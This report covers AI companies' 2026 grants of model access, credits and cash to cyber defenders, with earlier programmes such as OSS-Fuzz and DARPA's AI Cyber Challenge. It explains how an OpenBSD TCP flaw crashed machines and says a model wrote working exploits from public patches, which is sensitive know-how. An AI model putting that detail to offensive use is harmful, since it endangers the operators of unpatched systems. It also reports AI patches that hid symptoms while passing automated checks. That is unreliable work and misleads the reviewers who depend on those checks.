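# AI companies giving computing power and model access to cyber defenders

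## What is given, to whom, and why

Several AI companies give free or subsidised use of their models to people who defend computer systems against attack. Some of these people work on security teams at large firms, some run essential services such as water supply, and some, often volunteers, maintain open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The models are mostly frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and they can find flaws in a program's code that an attacker could use. The companies hope defenders will find and repair those flaws first. The largest pledges were made in 2026, when Anthropic promised up to $100 million in April and OpenAI promised $1 billion in September. "Donating compute" is a convenient name for all this, since running a model takes a lot of computing power, but what recipients have to do differs greatly from one gift to another.

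### How a flaw becomes an attack, and how a patch stops it

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to break in, steal data or disrupt a system. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, a free operating system with a reputation for security. Firewalls and routers often run OpenBSD, and the flaw let anyone who could connect to such a machine crash it.

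The flaw is in the code for TCP, the protocol most computers on the internet use to exchange data. TCP numbers the data it sends, and the receiving machine acknowledges what has arrived. OpenBSD has supported an extension since 1998 that lets the receiver acknowledge separate stretches of data, so the sender only has to resend the gaps. The sender keeps a list of those gaps and updates it with every acknowledgement.

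Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* how this goes wrong. OpenBSD checked that the end of each acknowledged stretch was plausible but never checked the start, which is usually harmless. However, it also compared two positions in the data by subtracting one from the other and looking at the sign of the result, which works only while they lie within 2^31 (about 2.1 billion) of each other. If an attacker sent an acknowledgement whose start lay roughly that far from the real data, two comparisons gave wrong results, and the machine treated the start as both below the gap and above everything the other side had acknowledged so far. The first error made it delete the only gap on its list, and the second made it attach a new gap to the end of the now empty list. The kernel, the core of the operating system, then tried to write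 to a location that did not exist, and the machine crashed.

An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability in an attack. Here it would be a stream of such malformed acknowledgements, which could keep a company's firewall crashing for as long as the attacker liked. It would not give the attacker any data or control of the machine. In *OpenBSD 7.9*, an article for the German technology site heise, Plura writes that probably nobody ever used it. The same model found a much worse flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, that let a stranger on the internet take complete control of certain servers.

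A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. The patch in OpenBSD (2026) needed three lines. Two of them skip any acknowledgement that starts too early, and the third stops the code from attaching a gap to an empty list. Users were protected only once they installed the patch. bluhm (2026) told them in *OpenBSD Errata* on 20 March that it was available. Owners of the common types of machine could get it through OpenBSD's update tool, while the rest had to patch the source code and rebuild the kernel themselves. Anyone who had done either by April was already protected against this vulnerability when Anthropic made its announcement.

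Anyone who had not installed a patch was arguably worse off after its release, because attackers can read patches too. Carlini and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug". They gave Mythos Preview public information about old flaws in Linux, the system that runs most of the world's servers. For each flaw, this included the code change that had fixed it and its CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The model then wrote working exploits without further help, each of which would previously have taken a skilled researcher days or weeks.

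Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw privately tells the maintainer, the person responsible for the project, before publishing the details. The industry's convention, according to Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), is to publish after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps the 90 days for flaws that the company reports before 1 January 2027. For flaws reported later, the company aims to shorten this to 30 days for the most serious and 45 for the others.

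### Why the same model serves both sides

Someone who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may intend to repair the code or to attack whoever runs it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives this example and acknowledges that restrictions meant to stop attackers have hindered honest security work.

Developers also can't easily build a model that only defends. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview became able to exploit flaws through general improvements in coding and reasoning, not specific training, and the same improvements made it better at patching. Defenders can also use exploits to judge how serious a flaw is. The FreeBSD flaw looked harmless in the source code because the system has a standard protection against that kind of error, but the model's working exploit showed that the protection did not apply at that spot. A defender whose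 model refused to write exploits might well have given the flaw low priority.

A company can choose who gets its model's capabilities, at least until someone else builds an equally good model. If that model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters and run it without the developer's permission, so companies can no longer control who has those capabilities.

### What a search costs

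To find the OpenBSD flaw, Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model to find a vulnerability. To stop a thousand copies of the model from finding the same bug, they pointed each one at a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain something interesting. Each copy read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and reported either a flaw or that it had found none. A final copy read the reports and removed the trivial ones.

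About a thousand such runs over OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure is misleading because nobody could have known beforehand which run to pay for. A similar search of FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost roughly $10,000. Because code changes, these searches need to be repeated.

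These sums are small for a bank, but many open-source projects cannot afford them. *The Unpaid Backbone of Open Source* (Gooding, 2024) reports on a survey of 437 maintainers by the software company Tidelift, in which 60% were unpaid and 60% had considered quitting. Operators of essential services have also long lacked the budget, staff and time for cyber defence, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). They also have to maintain operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines, and sometimes they cannot patch these computers without interrupting the service.

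Paying for the model is only part of the expense. A search produces suspected vulnerabilities that nobody has checked yet. Someone has to triage them, which means working out whether each one is real, new and serious. Someone then has to write a patch, test it and get it to users. Trail of Bits, a security firm whose engineers do this work, reports in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) that finding the bugs has become the easy part.

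### Five kinds of gift

Most of the large sums are usage credits, which are prepaid allowances for running a company's models, valued at the company's list price. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Mythos Preview at $25 for every million tokens the model reads and $125 for every million it writes. A token is a fragment of text about the size of a short word. If the OpenBSD search was priced the same way, $100 million would pay for about 5,000 more such searches. Credits suit organisations that already have security staff, because the recipient still has to run the search and deal with what it finds. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Anthropic followed in August with $35 million for organisations that help maintainers secure their projects.

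Access to a restricted model is separate from who pays for it. In April 2026 the general public could not buy Mythos Preview. Anthropic admitted a dozen launch partners, itself included, and more than 40 other organisations, and said that participants would pay the list price once the credits ran out. A large company in the programme might therefore one day pay full price and still have access that its competitors could not get. In such arrangements, generally called trusted access, the developer vets users and gives them abilities that it blocks for everyone else. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a halfway version, which puts the successor model inside other firms' security products. Customers receive a suggested patch or an alert but cannot ask the model for an exploit.

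The company can also run the scan itself, as it did for OpenBSD, where nobody needed an account, credits or any knowledge of AI to get the bug report. Anthropic (2026) describes the process on its public dashboard for these scans. Its models search open-source code for flaws, outside security firms try to reproduce them, and the maintainers receive a report on those that are confirmed. Some reports skip the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for the raw findings. The dashboard's main measure of quality is the true positive rate, the share of checked findings that the checkers judged to be real. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines real findings broadly, including flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainer does not plan to fix. The scans are free for the maintainers, but handling the reports takes work.

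Some programmes also provide engineers to do some of that work. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), launched in June, staff from Trail of Bits use OpenAI's models on open-source projects whose maintainers have agreed to take part. They reproduce each finding by hand, discard duplicates, correct the severity ratings (models tend to rate everything as critical) and write patches in the form the project prefers. Some of their help isn't tied to a particular flaw. For python.org, the website of the Python programming language, they set up a security check that runs automatically whenever the code changes. Trail of Bits suspects that contributions like this may be worth more than the bug fixes. OpenAI's programme for utilities and local governments similarly offers training and hands-on assistance.

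The last kind of gift is cash, which is by far the smallest in amount and the only one that a project can spend on something other than a donor's product. Alongside its credits, Anthropic gave $2.5 million to two security initiatives at the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. A few weeks earlier, the Linux Foundation (2026) had announced $12.5 million from seven donors, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the same announcement, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, said that grant money alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing for open-source security teams, and that the teams needed help processing the reports.

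Companies rarely break down the totals they announce by type of support. OpenAI's single figure of $1 billion covers subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships.

### What the companies say it is for

The companies most often say that their purpose is to give defenders time. Anthropic speaks of a "head start", a period in which defenders have a capability that attackers do not yet have. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) calls it a "defender's window" and warns that it is narrowing. The week before, OpenAI had published *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter backed by more than 150 organisations, which predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated within months. The head start is useful only if patches reach users' machines before it ends.

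This support rests on a forecast about the attacker-defender balance, which is how hard attacks are to carry out compared with how hard they are to prevent. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead in the long run. They compare language models to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input until something breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard defensive tool. The researchers are less confident about the period before then, and say attackers could have the advantage if AI companies release their models carelessly.

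Recipients themselves stress relief from cost as the purpose. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026) writes as head of the Linux Foundation, which was both a launch partner and a channel for the money. He describes advanced security tools as a luxury that maintainers have had to do without, and argues that only free access will get the new ones into wide use. OpenAI makes the same case for water utilities, community banks and local governments, and says it is starting "where the gap is greatest". Both assume that price, rather than a shortage of people to act on what a model finds, is a large part of what has held these defenders back.

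Another reason for giving defenders access is to help them prepare for when everybody has such models. Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it eventually wanted to let customers use models of that class at scale, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. In the meantime, the owners of the most important code could start securing it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) predicts that many other AI companies will have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and that some could release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic wanted software makers to have changed their habits by then, and said it would gradually shift its own support from finding flaws to getting them fixed.

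## Programmes before 2026

Technology companies were helping open-source projects with security years before the 2026 pledges. Google has tested such projects for free on its own machines since December 2016. OpenAI launched a small grant programme for cyber defence in 2023, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave model credits to a US government contest that ended in August 2025. Google's service and the contest produced detailed records of the flaws found and what happened to them.

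### OSS-Fuzz

Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzzers, the programs that Carlini and colleagues compare with language models. To use a modern fuzzer, someone first writes a harness, a short piece of code that passes input to the part of the software under test. The fuzzer then takes a few sample inputs, alters them slightly and runs the software on each one, recording which lines of code execute. If an altered input reaches lines that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further, so it gradually reaches code deeper in the program. The fuzzer also saves any input that causes a crash, and developers can usually reproduce the crash by running that input again.

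To use the service, a project has to make its code public, write its own harnesses and give Google instructions for building the software. According to Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, Google's machines then rebuild the project, usually once a day, and fuzz it for about ten minutes by default. If something crashes, the system files a report, which stays private for 90 days or until the project fixes the bug, whichever comes first. Google's *Bug Disclosure Guidelines* allow up to 14 more days if the developers have already scheduled a patch.

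In its first five months, OSS-Fuzz found more than 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017). Seventeen of these were in FFmpeg, the video library that Anthropic's researchers were still searching in 2026. Joining the service and fixing the bugs it found took work, often by people who maintained the software in their spare time. Google therefore began paying important projects $1,000 for joining and up to $20,000 for thorough integration, such as writing harnesses that reached more than 80% of the code. By February 2023, it had paid over $600,000 to more than 65 contributors and was raising the maximum to $30,000 per project (Google, 2023).

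By May 2025, according to Google, 1,000 projects had found and repaired more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs with the help of OSS-Fuzz. Shirai and colleagues, who work at Japanese universities, collected 72,660 reports from the service's public tracker and found that 56,173, or 77%, were marked "Fixed". The rest included reports that were still open or could not be reproduced.

Maintainers also fixed these bugs quickly. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Keller and colleagues of 44,102 reports, in which the median bug had existed for 324 days but maintainers dealt with it within two days of detection. It probably helped that a typical report included the crashing input and the range of code changes in which the bug first appeared. Another cited study, by Ding and colleagues, found that maintainers were less likely to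 fix bugs they could not reproduce.

But OSS-Fuzz can only test code that a harness reaches. In December 2024, a researcher at the code-hosting company GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, which the operating system Ubuntu uses to open video and audio files. OSS-Fuzz had been testing GStreamer for seven years. According to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, GStreamer had only two active harnesses, while OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 139. GStreamer's two harnesses reached about 19% of its code.

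A fuzzer can also miss flaws in code that its harness reaches. In the same article, the researcher describes a web server in which a fuzzer ran one function 1,910 times without finding a problem. A padding value of exactly 4,312 would have made the function divide by zero and crash, but the fuzzer never tried it. The fuzzer tracked which lines ran but not the values they ran with, so nothing guided it towards that number.

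The researcher also blames false confidence. Many maintainers are not security experts, and after enrolling a project they may feel that it is "protected by Google" and forget about it. Some projects no longer build on Google's machines, so they are not tested.

GitHub donates skilled labour rather than machine time, by paying staff to audit popular open-source projects. The two can be combined. In 2021, a member of the same team helped to secure Exiv2, a library that reads and writes the descriptive data in image files, and enrolled it in OSS-Fuzz, which then found several vulnerabilities. Other researchers were still reporting new ones in 2025. The GitHub researcher's explanation is that people who fuzz media formats concentrate on the code that reads files, which is the obvious target for an attacker, and neglect the code that writes them.

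### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a government agency for health research. Teams had to build systems that could find and patch vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final. According to DARPA (2025), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in model credits for the final, or $50,000 per team, after smaller gifts for the semifinal. The teams agreed to release their systems as open-source software afterwards.

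In the contest's scored round, the systems ran unattended for about 143 hours on real programs, most of which contained vulnerabilities the organisers had planted. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give the most thorough account of the contest. Many of them work at Georgia Tech, which also supplied part of the winning team. They explain that the organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, basing them on old ones, so that the language models could not just reproduce answers from their training data.

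The scoring favoured repairing flaws over finding them. A patch earned up to six points, while an input that proved a flaw by crashing the program earned up to two. Both values fell over time, to half for a last-minute submission. Teams also earned up to one point for judging whether a warning from another tool was genuine, and up to seven for correctly linking a flaw to its patch and any such warning. A team lost 6% of its score on a challenge if half of its submissions there were wrong, and 13% if 60% were wrong. Without the 16.3 points it lost for inaccuracy, the security company Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits to second place.

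DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA first gave the number of planted vulnerabilities as 70 and later corrected it. Submitting a patch took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

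Some of the 63 planted flaws could be found without AI. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same software under ideal conditions, and it found 34 of them. The contestants' systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed. The researchers credit this mainly to language models, which could work out what a complicated file format required or which input would get past a check.

DARPA also announced an average cost of about $152 per task and compared this with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is misleading because the $152 is the cost of one successful submission of any kind, including a correct verdict on somebody else's warning, according to Carney's slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*. Total spending was $359,000 according to the same slides,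 or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that the systems patched. That figure overstates the cost of using one system, because seven systems were working on the same flaws, but the cost per patched flaw is closer to what a bounty pays for.

The seven teams spent $82,000 of the $350,000 in model credits available to them in the scored round, where each could use up to $50,000. Five used less than a quarter of their allowance, partly because some systems broke down. Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems stopped partway through, and Team Atlanta won largely because its system kept running. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliable engineering was a bigger obstacle than the techniques themselves.

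After the final, DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. By March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, and DARPA had paid out $830,000, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Companies that run essential services were harder to persuade, and Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five. Some did not understand how the systems would work in their environment, others thought their own staff were enough, and others wanted the help but could not get permission to accept it.

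### OpenAI's first grants

OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program was much smaller, with $1 million set aside in 2023 to award in units of $10,000 as model credits, cash or an equivalent. The program excluded offensive projects and asked recipients to plan on sharing their work as widely as possible. It received over 600 applications in about a year, and the fund could cover at most 100 grants.

OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) describes eight of the funded projects. Only one, at Boston University, aimed to make language models better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities in code. Three were about protecting AI systems. David Wagner's laboratory at Berkeley worked on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Adam Breuer's laboratory at Dartmouth studied attacks that reconstruct a model's private training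 data. The company Mithril Security built a way to send data to an AI provider so that even the provider's administrators cannot see it.

Of the other four grantees, the company Coguard used AI to detect badly configured software, a common cause of security incidents. A group at Santa Cruz was designing agents that respond to network intruders on their own. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, an individual grantee, offered training in language models to journalists, students and investigators of atrocities. Researchers at MIT were automating decisions in red-teaming, where defenders attack their own systems to test them. This is close to the offensive work that OpenAI had ruled out.

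OpenAI also gave free ChatGPT Plus accounts to many people in cybersecurity and planned to add business accounts, starting with Uganda's research and education network. It did not publish how much of the $1 million it had spent, how many projects it had funded or what they had achieved, and it offered no measure for judging the programme. A count of repaired flaws would be a poor measure because the programme mostly funded research.

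### What the programmes depended on

A one-off donation can clear a project's backlog of bugs, but it does nothing about flaws that developers add later. Results from OSS-Fuzz show why repeated searches are needed. Shirai and colleagues (2025) measured how often projects found bugs in each successive fuzzing session. In the first session, 36% of projects found at least one, and in the second, 20%. The rate fell below 5% by the 26th session, then settled at around 2% for as long as the researchers could track it, more than 2,000 sessions. At that rate, a project that runs one session a day would find bugs in about seven sessions a year. Many of these later bugs are new. An earlier study that the researchers cite found that recent code changes had introduced 77% of the bugs OSS-Fuzz reported.

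Fuzzing needs continued computing time, but the harnesses may need less upkeep than expected. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) covers 510 projects in OSS-Fuzz and reports that old harnesses kept finding bugs without updates as long as they still built. The GStreamer case suggests that the greater danger is code that never had a harness.

Automatic checks worked much better for finding bugs than for fixing them. If an input crashes a program every time, the program almost certainly has a bug, though it may not be a security problem. It is harder to tell whether a patch is right. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI agents the contest's planted flaws, along with inputs that triggered them, and checked automatically that each patched program built, no longer crashed on those inputs, and passed its existing tests. Two reviewers then read the patches that had passed these checks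 and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 26 of 57 from an agent built specially for patching.

Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause, for example by putting a fixed limit on a loop that should not have run forever. Others broke something that the tests did not cover, such as the colours at the edges of an image. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, and newer models may well make fewer such mistakes. The models cost about $341 to run, but checking their work by hand took two person-weeks.

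Most of these programmes also relied on a company that could stop giving. Google's *OSS-Fuzz Reward Program Rules* allow it to cancel the rewards at any time. Google has not done so, but in October 2026 it suspended a different programme, a bug bounty for its own open-source software, until 2027. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, quotes the company's reason, a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". The bounty paid outsiders to help Google, so it was not a gift in the same sense, but the case shows that a large number of invalid reports can lead even a very rich company to suspend a programme.

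Open-source tools offer some protection against this. If Google ended OSS-Fuzz, projects could run the underlying software themselves, though they would have to pay for the machines. Anyone can also download the systems from the AI Cyber Challenge. But Zhang and colleagues point out that these were built to run on clusters of rented computers with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, which is too much for many individual developers. The systems also need language models, and only one team used an open-weight model in the final. According to Carney's slides, each team's three most-used models all came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

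## The commitments of 2026 and how they are built

OpenAI's first grant programme for cyber defence, in 2023, offered $1 million. The company pledged $10 million in February 2026 and $1 billion in September. Anthropic announced help for defenders in April, June, August and October, but named a new sum only in April and August. Google introduced the Fairwind Program on 2 September. Flynn (2026) describes it in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* as limited access to Google's security tools for governments and trusted partners. In October, Anthropic launched its Cyber Mission, which helps companies that protect power grids and water systems, and scans open-source code for free (Anthropic, 2026).

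The table lists the main pledges in order. A dash means that no figure or condition is publicly known.

| Date (2026) | Donor and programme | Amount | Form | Recipients | Duration | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI, Cybersecurity Grant Program | $10 million | Credits | Teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure | – | – |
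| 17 March | Seven donors, through the Linux Foundation | $12.5 million | Cash | Two security initiatives, for work with maintainers | – | – |
| 7 April | Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million, plus $4 million | Credits, plus cash | Credits: 11 outside launch partners and over 40 other organisations. Cash: open-source security bodies | Length of the "research preview", no end date | Anthropic to report publicly within 90 days |
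| 2 June | Anthropic, Glasswing extension | No new sum | Access to Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | – | – |
| 22 June | OpenAI, Patch the Planet | – | Engineers' time, accounts, credits | Selected open-source projects | A week of an engineer's time per project | – |
| 21 August | Anthropic, Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million | Credits | Organisations that help maintainers | – | Anthropic to name the first recipients |
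| 2 September | Google, Fairwind Program | – | Limited access | Governments and trusted partners | – | – |
| 3 September | OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion | Subsidised access, perhaps also training and support | Essential services, local governments, small banks, nonprofits, maintainers | Target of six months | – |
| 8 October | Anthropic, Cyber Mission | – | Models, engineers, threat research, free scans | 11 founding partners, and open-source projects that opt in | "Long-term" | – |

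Several smaller offers do not fit in the table. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities "up to $1 million" in free credits, access and technical help. It's unclear whether $1 million was the total or the limit for each recipient. On 23 September, OpenAI offered Ukraine's government access to Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, to protect civilian infrastructure.

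Anthropic started a programme for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments in June. The company says it has since given models and technical support to more than half of US states (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*). Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, writes that Anthropic has "offered" them, a weaker claim because a state can decline an offer or never use it.

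Google mostly gives defenders early access. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports that the new model went first to a select group in the Fairwind Program. Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* describes a similar offer to Japanese government agencies, financial institutions and operators of critical infrastructure. Early access may be worth a lot to a defender, but it has no list price, so nobody can add its value to a total.

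Microsoft, which owns GitHub, gives partly through GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund. Microsoft's *From capability to responsibility* (2026) mentions the fund and warns that a surge of AI-found flaws could overwhelm small teams of maintainers. According to Particle.news' *Tech Giants Commit $12.5 Million to Linux Foundation Effort*, GitHub has added $5.5 million to the fund in "Azure credits and funding". Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing service, so part of this sum is again the donor's own product. Microsoft's European Security Program, which began before 2026, offers European governments free information about attackers and their methods, which is useful but isn't computing power.

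### Adding up the pledges

The four pledges of credits or subsidised access with a stated dollar value total $1.145 billion, and OpenAI's September pledge makes up 87% of that. Anthropic describes its $35 million fund as new and as building on Glasswing, so it is probably in addition to the $100 million pledged for Glasswing.

The cash is harder to add up, because Anthropic may have announced the same money twice. In April, it said that it had donated $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, the same two initiatives that the March grant funded. This was probably its share of that grant. The grant's seven donors belong to five corporate groups, since Google owns Google DeepMind and Microsoft owns GitHub. If the five had paid equal shares, each would have given $2.5 million, and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says in the Linux Foundation's announcement that it gave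 exactly this much. If Anthropic's donation was part of the grant, the cash in the two announcements falls from $16.5 million to $14 million, a little over 1% of the value of the credits and subsidised access.

### Ceilings and targets

In its April announcement, Anthropic first promises "up to $100M" in credits and further down simply "$100M". "Up to" sets a ceiling, so Anthropic would have kept that promise even if its partners had used only $30 million. A ceiling is reasonable because a company can't force its partners to run searches, but the figure then shows how much Anthropic was willing to give and very little about how much anyone received. Anthropic said that the credits would cover "substantial usage" and did not set a minimum.

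The June extension added about 150 organisations but did not add to the original $100 million in credits. If all 200 organisations share that amount, the average allowance falls to about $500,000, from about $2 million for the first 50. Anthropic did not say in June whether the new organisations would get credits. It said each would have to meet its security requirements before getting access, so some of the 150 it had chosen may have started much later or never.

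OpenAI set a target instead of a ceiling. It wants recipients to use the $1 billion within six months, by early March 2027, or about $167 million a month. To do that, they would have to run the equivalent of 50,000 of Anthropic's $20,000 OpenBSD searches, or about 275 a day. OpenAI is aiming the money at organisations with limited security resources, many of which would need help to use even a small part of it. OpenAI has not said what it will do if much of the sum is left in March.

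### What the billion dollars covers

OpenAI describes the $1 billion in two ways on the same page. In the introduction, it says the money covers subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships. In the section that sets the six-month target, it says it is committing $1 billion "in subsidized Daybreak access" and mentions no other form of help.

If the $1 billion covers only access, the training and support are extra and the pledge is worth more than $1 billion. If it also covers training and support, recipients get less than $1 billion of access. The split also affects what the pledge costs OpenAI, since the company pays full wages for an engineer's time but may spend much less on running a model than it charges for it.

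"Subsidised" is also vague, because a subsidy may cover the whole price or only part of it. OpenAI described the credits for water systems as "no-cost", but did not use that term for the $1 billion. If recipients pay half the list price and OpenAI counts only the discount towards its pledge, they will have to use $2 billion worth of access, and pay $1 billion themselves, before OpenAI meets the pledge. If it counts the full value of the access, it will meet the pledge after giving only $500 million in discounts. OpenAI has published neither the size of the discount nor its method of counting.

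Some press reports simplified the pledge. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*, described it as "$1 billion in AI credits", which suggests prepaid allowances that OpenAI did not promise. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools*, stayed closer to the original, writing that the company would subsidise access.

OpenAI is just as vague about where the commitment applies. It calls the commitment global but says that it will start with the United States and expand to partner countries "in the coming weeks". The American work includes a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat information among state and local governments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that OpenAI has not said how many organisations the first group contains.

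### List price and real cost

When an AI company gives away tokens, it loses what it spent to produce them, or the sale price if the recipient would otherwise have bought them. Once a company has trained a model, running it for one more user costs mainly chip time and electricity. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI disclosed this running cost when it announced its pledge, so outsiders can only set bounds on what the gifts cost.

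If a company has idle chips and the recipients would never have paid, the gift costs it no more than the running cost. If all its chips are busy, each donated search displaces one that a customer would have paid for, and the company loses something closer to the list price. It also loses the list price if the recipient would have bought the same use anyway. This last possibility matters for Glasswing because its launch partners include Apple, Microsoft, NVIDIA and JPMorganChase, which could easily have paid.

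Anthropic also chose the list price itself, at $25 per million input tokens (what the model reads) and $125 per million output tokens (what it writes). Because Mythos Preview was closed to the general public, that price could not be tested on the open market. At half the price, the same amount of use would have been a $50 million gift.

The $100 million in credits would buy about 2.9 trillion tokens if a model reads ten tokens for each one it writes, which is plausible for a search through a large body of code. At that ratio, ten million input tokens cost $250 and one million output tokens cost $125, so $375 buys 11 million tokens. About 2.7 trillion of the 2.9 trillion tokens would be input, and the rest, the output, would account for a third of the cost.

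The result depends on the assumed ratio of tokens read to tokens written. A model that reasons at length writes much more, which lowers the total. The $100 million in credits would buy 1.3 trillion tokens if the model wrote as much as it read, and 3.8 trillion if it read a hundred tokens for each one it wrote.

OpenAI puts the Linux kernel at more than 30 million lines of code. If a line contains about ten tokens, a model could read the whole kernel once for about $7,500, and 2.7 trillion input tokens would be enough for roughly 9,000 readings. A real search takes more than one reading, because a model goes back to the same files many times and runs the program to test its guesses. Still, the $100 million could pay for a great deal of searching, probably far more than the recipients have the staff to follow up on.

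OpenAI pledged $1 billion over six months. The Next Web (November 2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reported revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter. At that rate, the pledge equals about 5% of the company's revenue over six months.

The 5% figure compares a list price with actual income, so it overstates the burden. If running the models costs OpenAI half of what it charges, and the whole pledge goes on access that recipients would not otherwise have bought, the cost is $500 million, or 2.5% of revenue. Unused access and any payments by recipients would lower that cost, while training and technical support would raise it. Five per cent is probably near the top of the range, but that is still a large amount for a company to give away in half a year.

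### When the credits run out

Anthropic said its credits would last "throughout this research preview", the trial period for Mythos Preview, but gave no end date. It has since released Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. On 6 October it moved Glasswing's members into one of the three access tiers described in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). It did not say on the Glasswing page whether the preview had ended or what would happen to unused credits.

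Once their credits run out, participants can buy Mythos Preview at the list price from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all launch partners. Repeating a search on the scale of the OpenBSD one every month would cost about $240,000 a year, which few volunteer projects could afford. Anthropic directs maintainers to apply for access through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source.

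The future price for OpenAI's recipients is unknown. For example, a small water utility that builds its routine checks around Daybreak this winter cannot yet know what those checks will cost in the spring.

Johnson writes that Anthropic and OpenAI provide their technology to businesses and governments "free of charge". This is true of Glasswing only until the credits run out, and of OpenAI's $1 billion only if the subsidy covers the whole price. The companies also tend to announce donations together with products and services that may well help defenders but are not donations. When Anthropic launched its $35 million fund, it also made Mythos 5 available in Claude Security, a scanning product for business customers, who pay the standard rate for the tokens they use. OpenAI announced its $1 billion alongside more than 35 products and services from partner companies.

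### Credits against cash

Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund holds credits, not cash. Anthropic wants it to support three kinds of work: patching known flaws in widely used projects, automating scanning and patching in ways that other projects can copy, and trying designs that protect a project against whole classes of attack. It is starting with a few large pilot grants.

This work takes people as well as tokens. A foundation can use the credits to have a model draft a hundred patches, but it can't use them to pay the engineer who reads the drafts or to try another company's model. Credits are worth their face value only to a recipient that would otherwise have spent the same amount on the same model.

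Cash grants don't have these limits. Alpha-Omega, one of the two initiatives that manage the March grant, pays for security audits and places experts inside open-source projects. According to the Linux Foundation, it has made more than 70 grants totaling over $20 million, an average of a little under $300,000 each. At that average, $12.5 million would pay for about 44 more.

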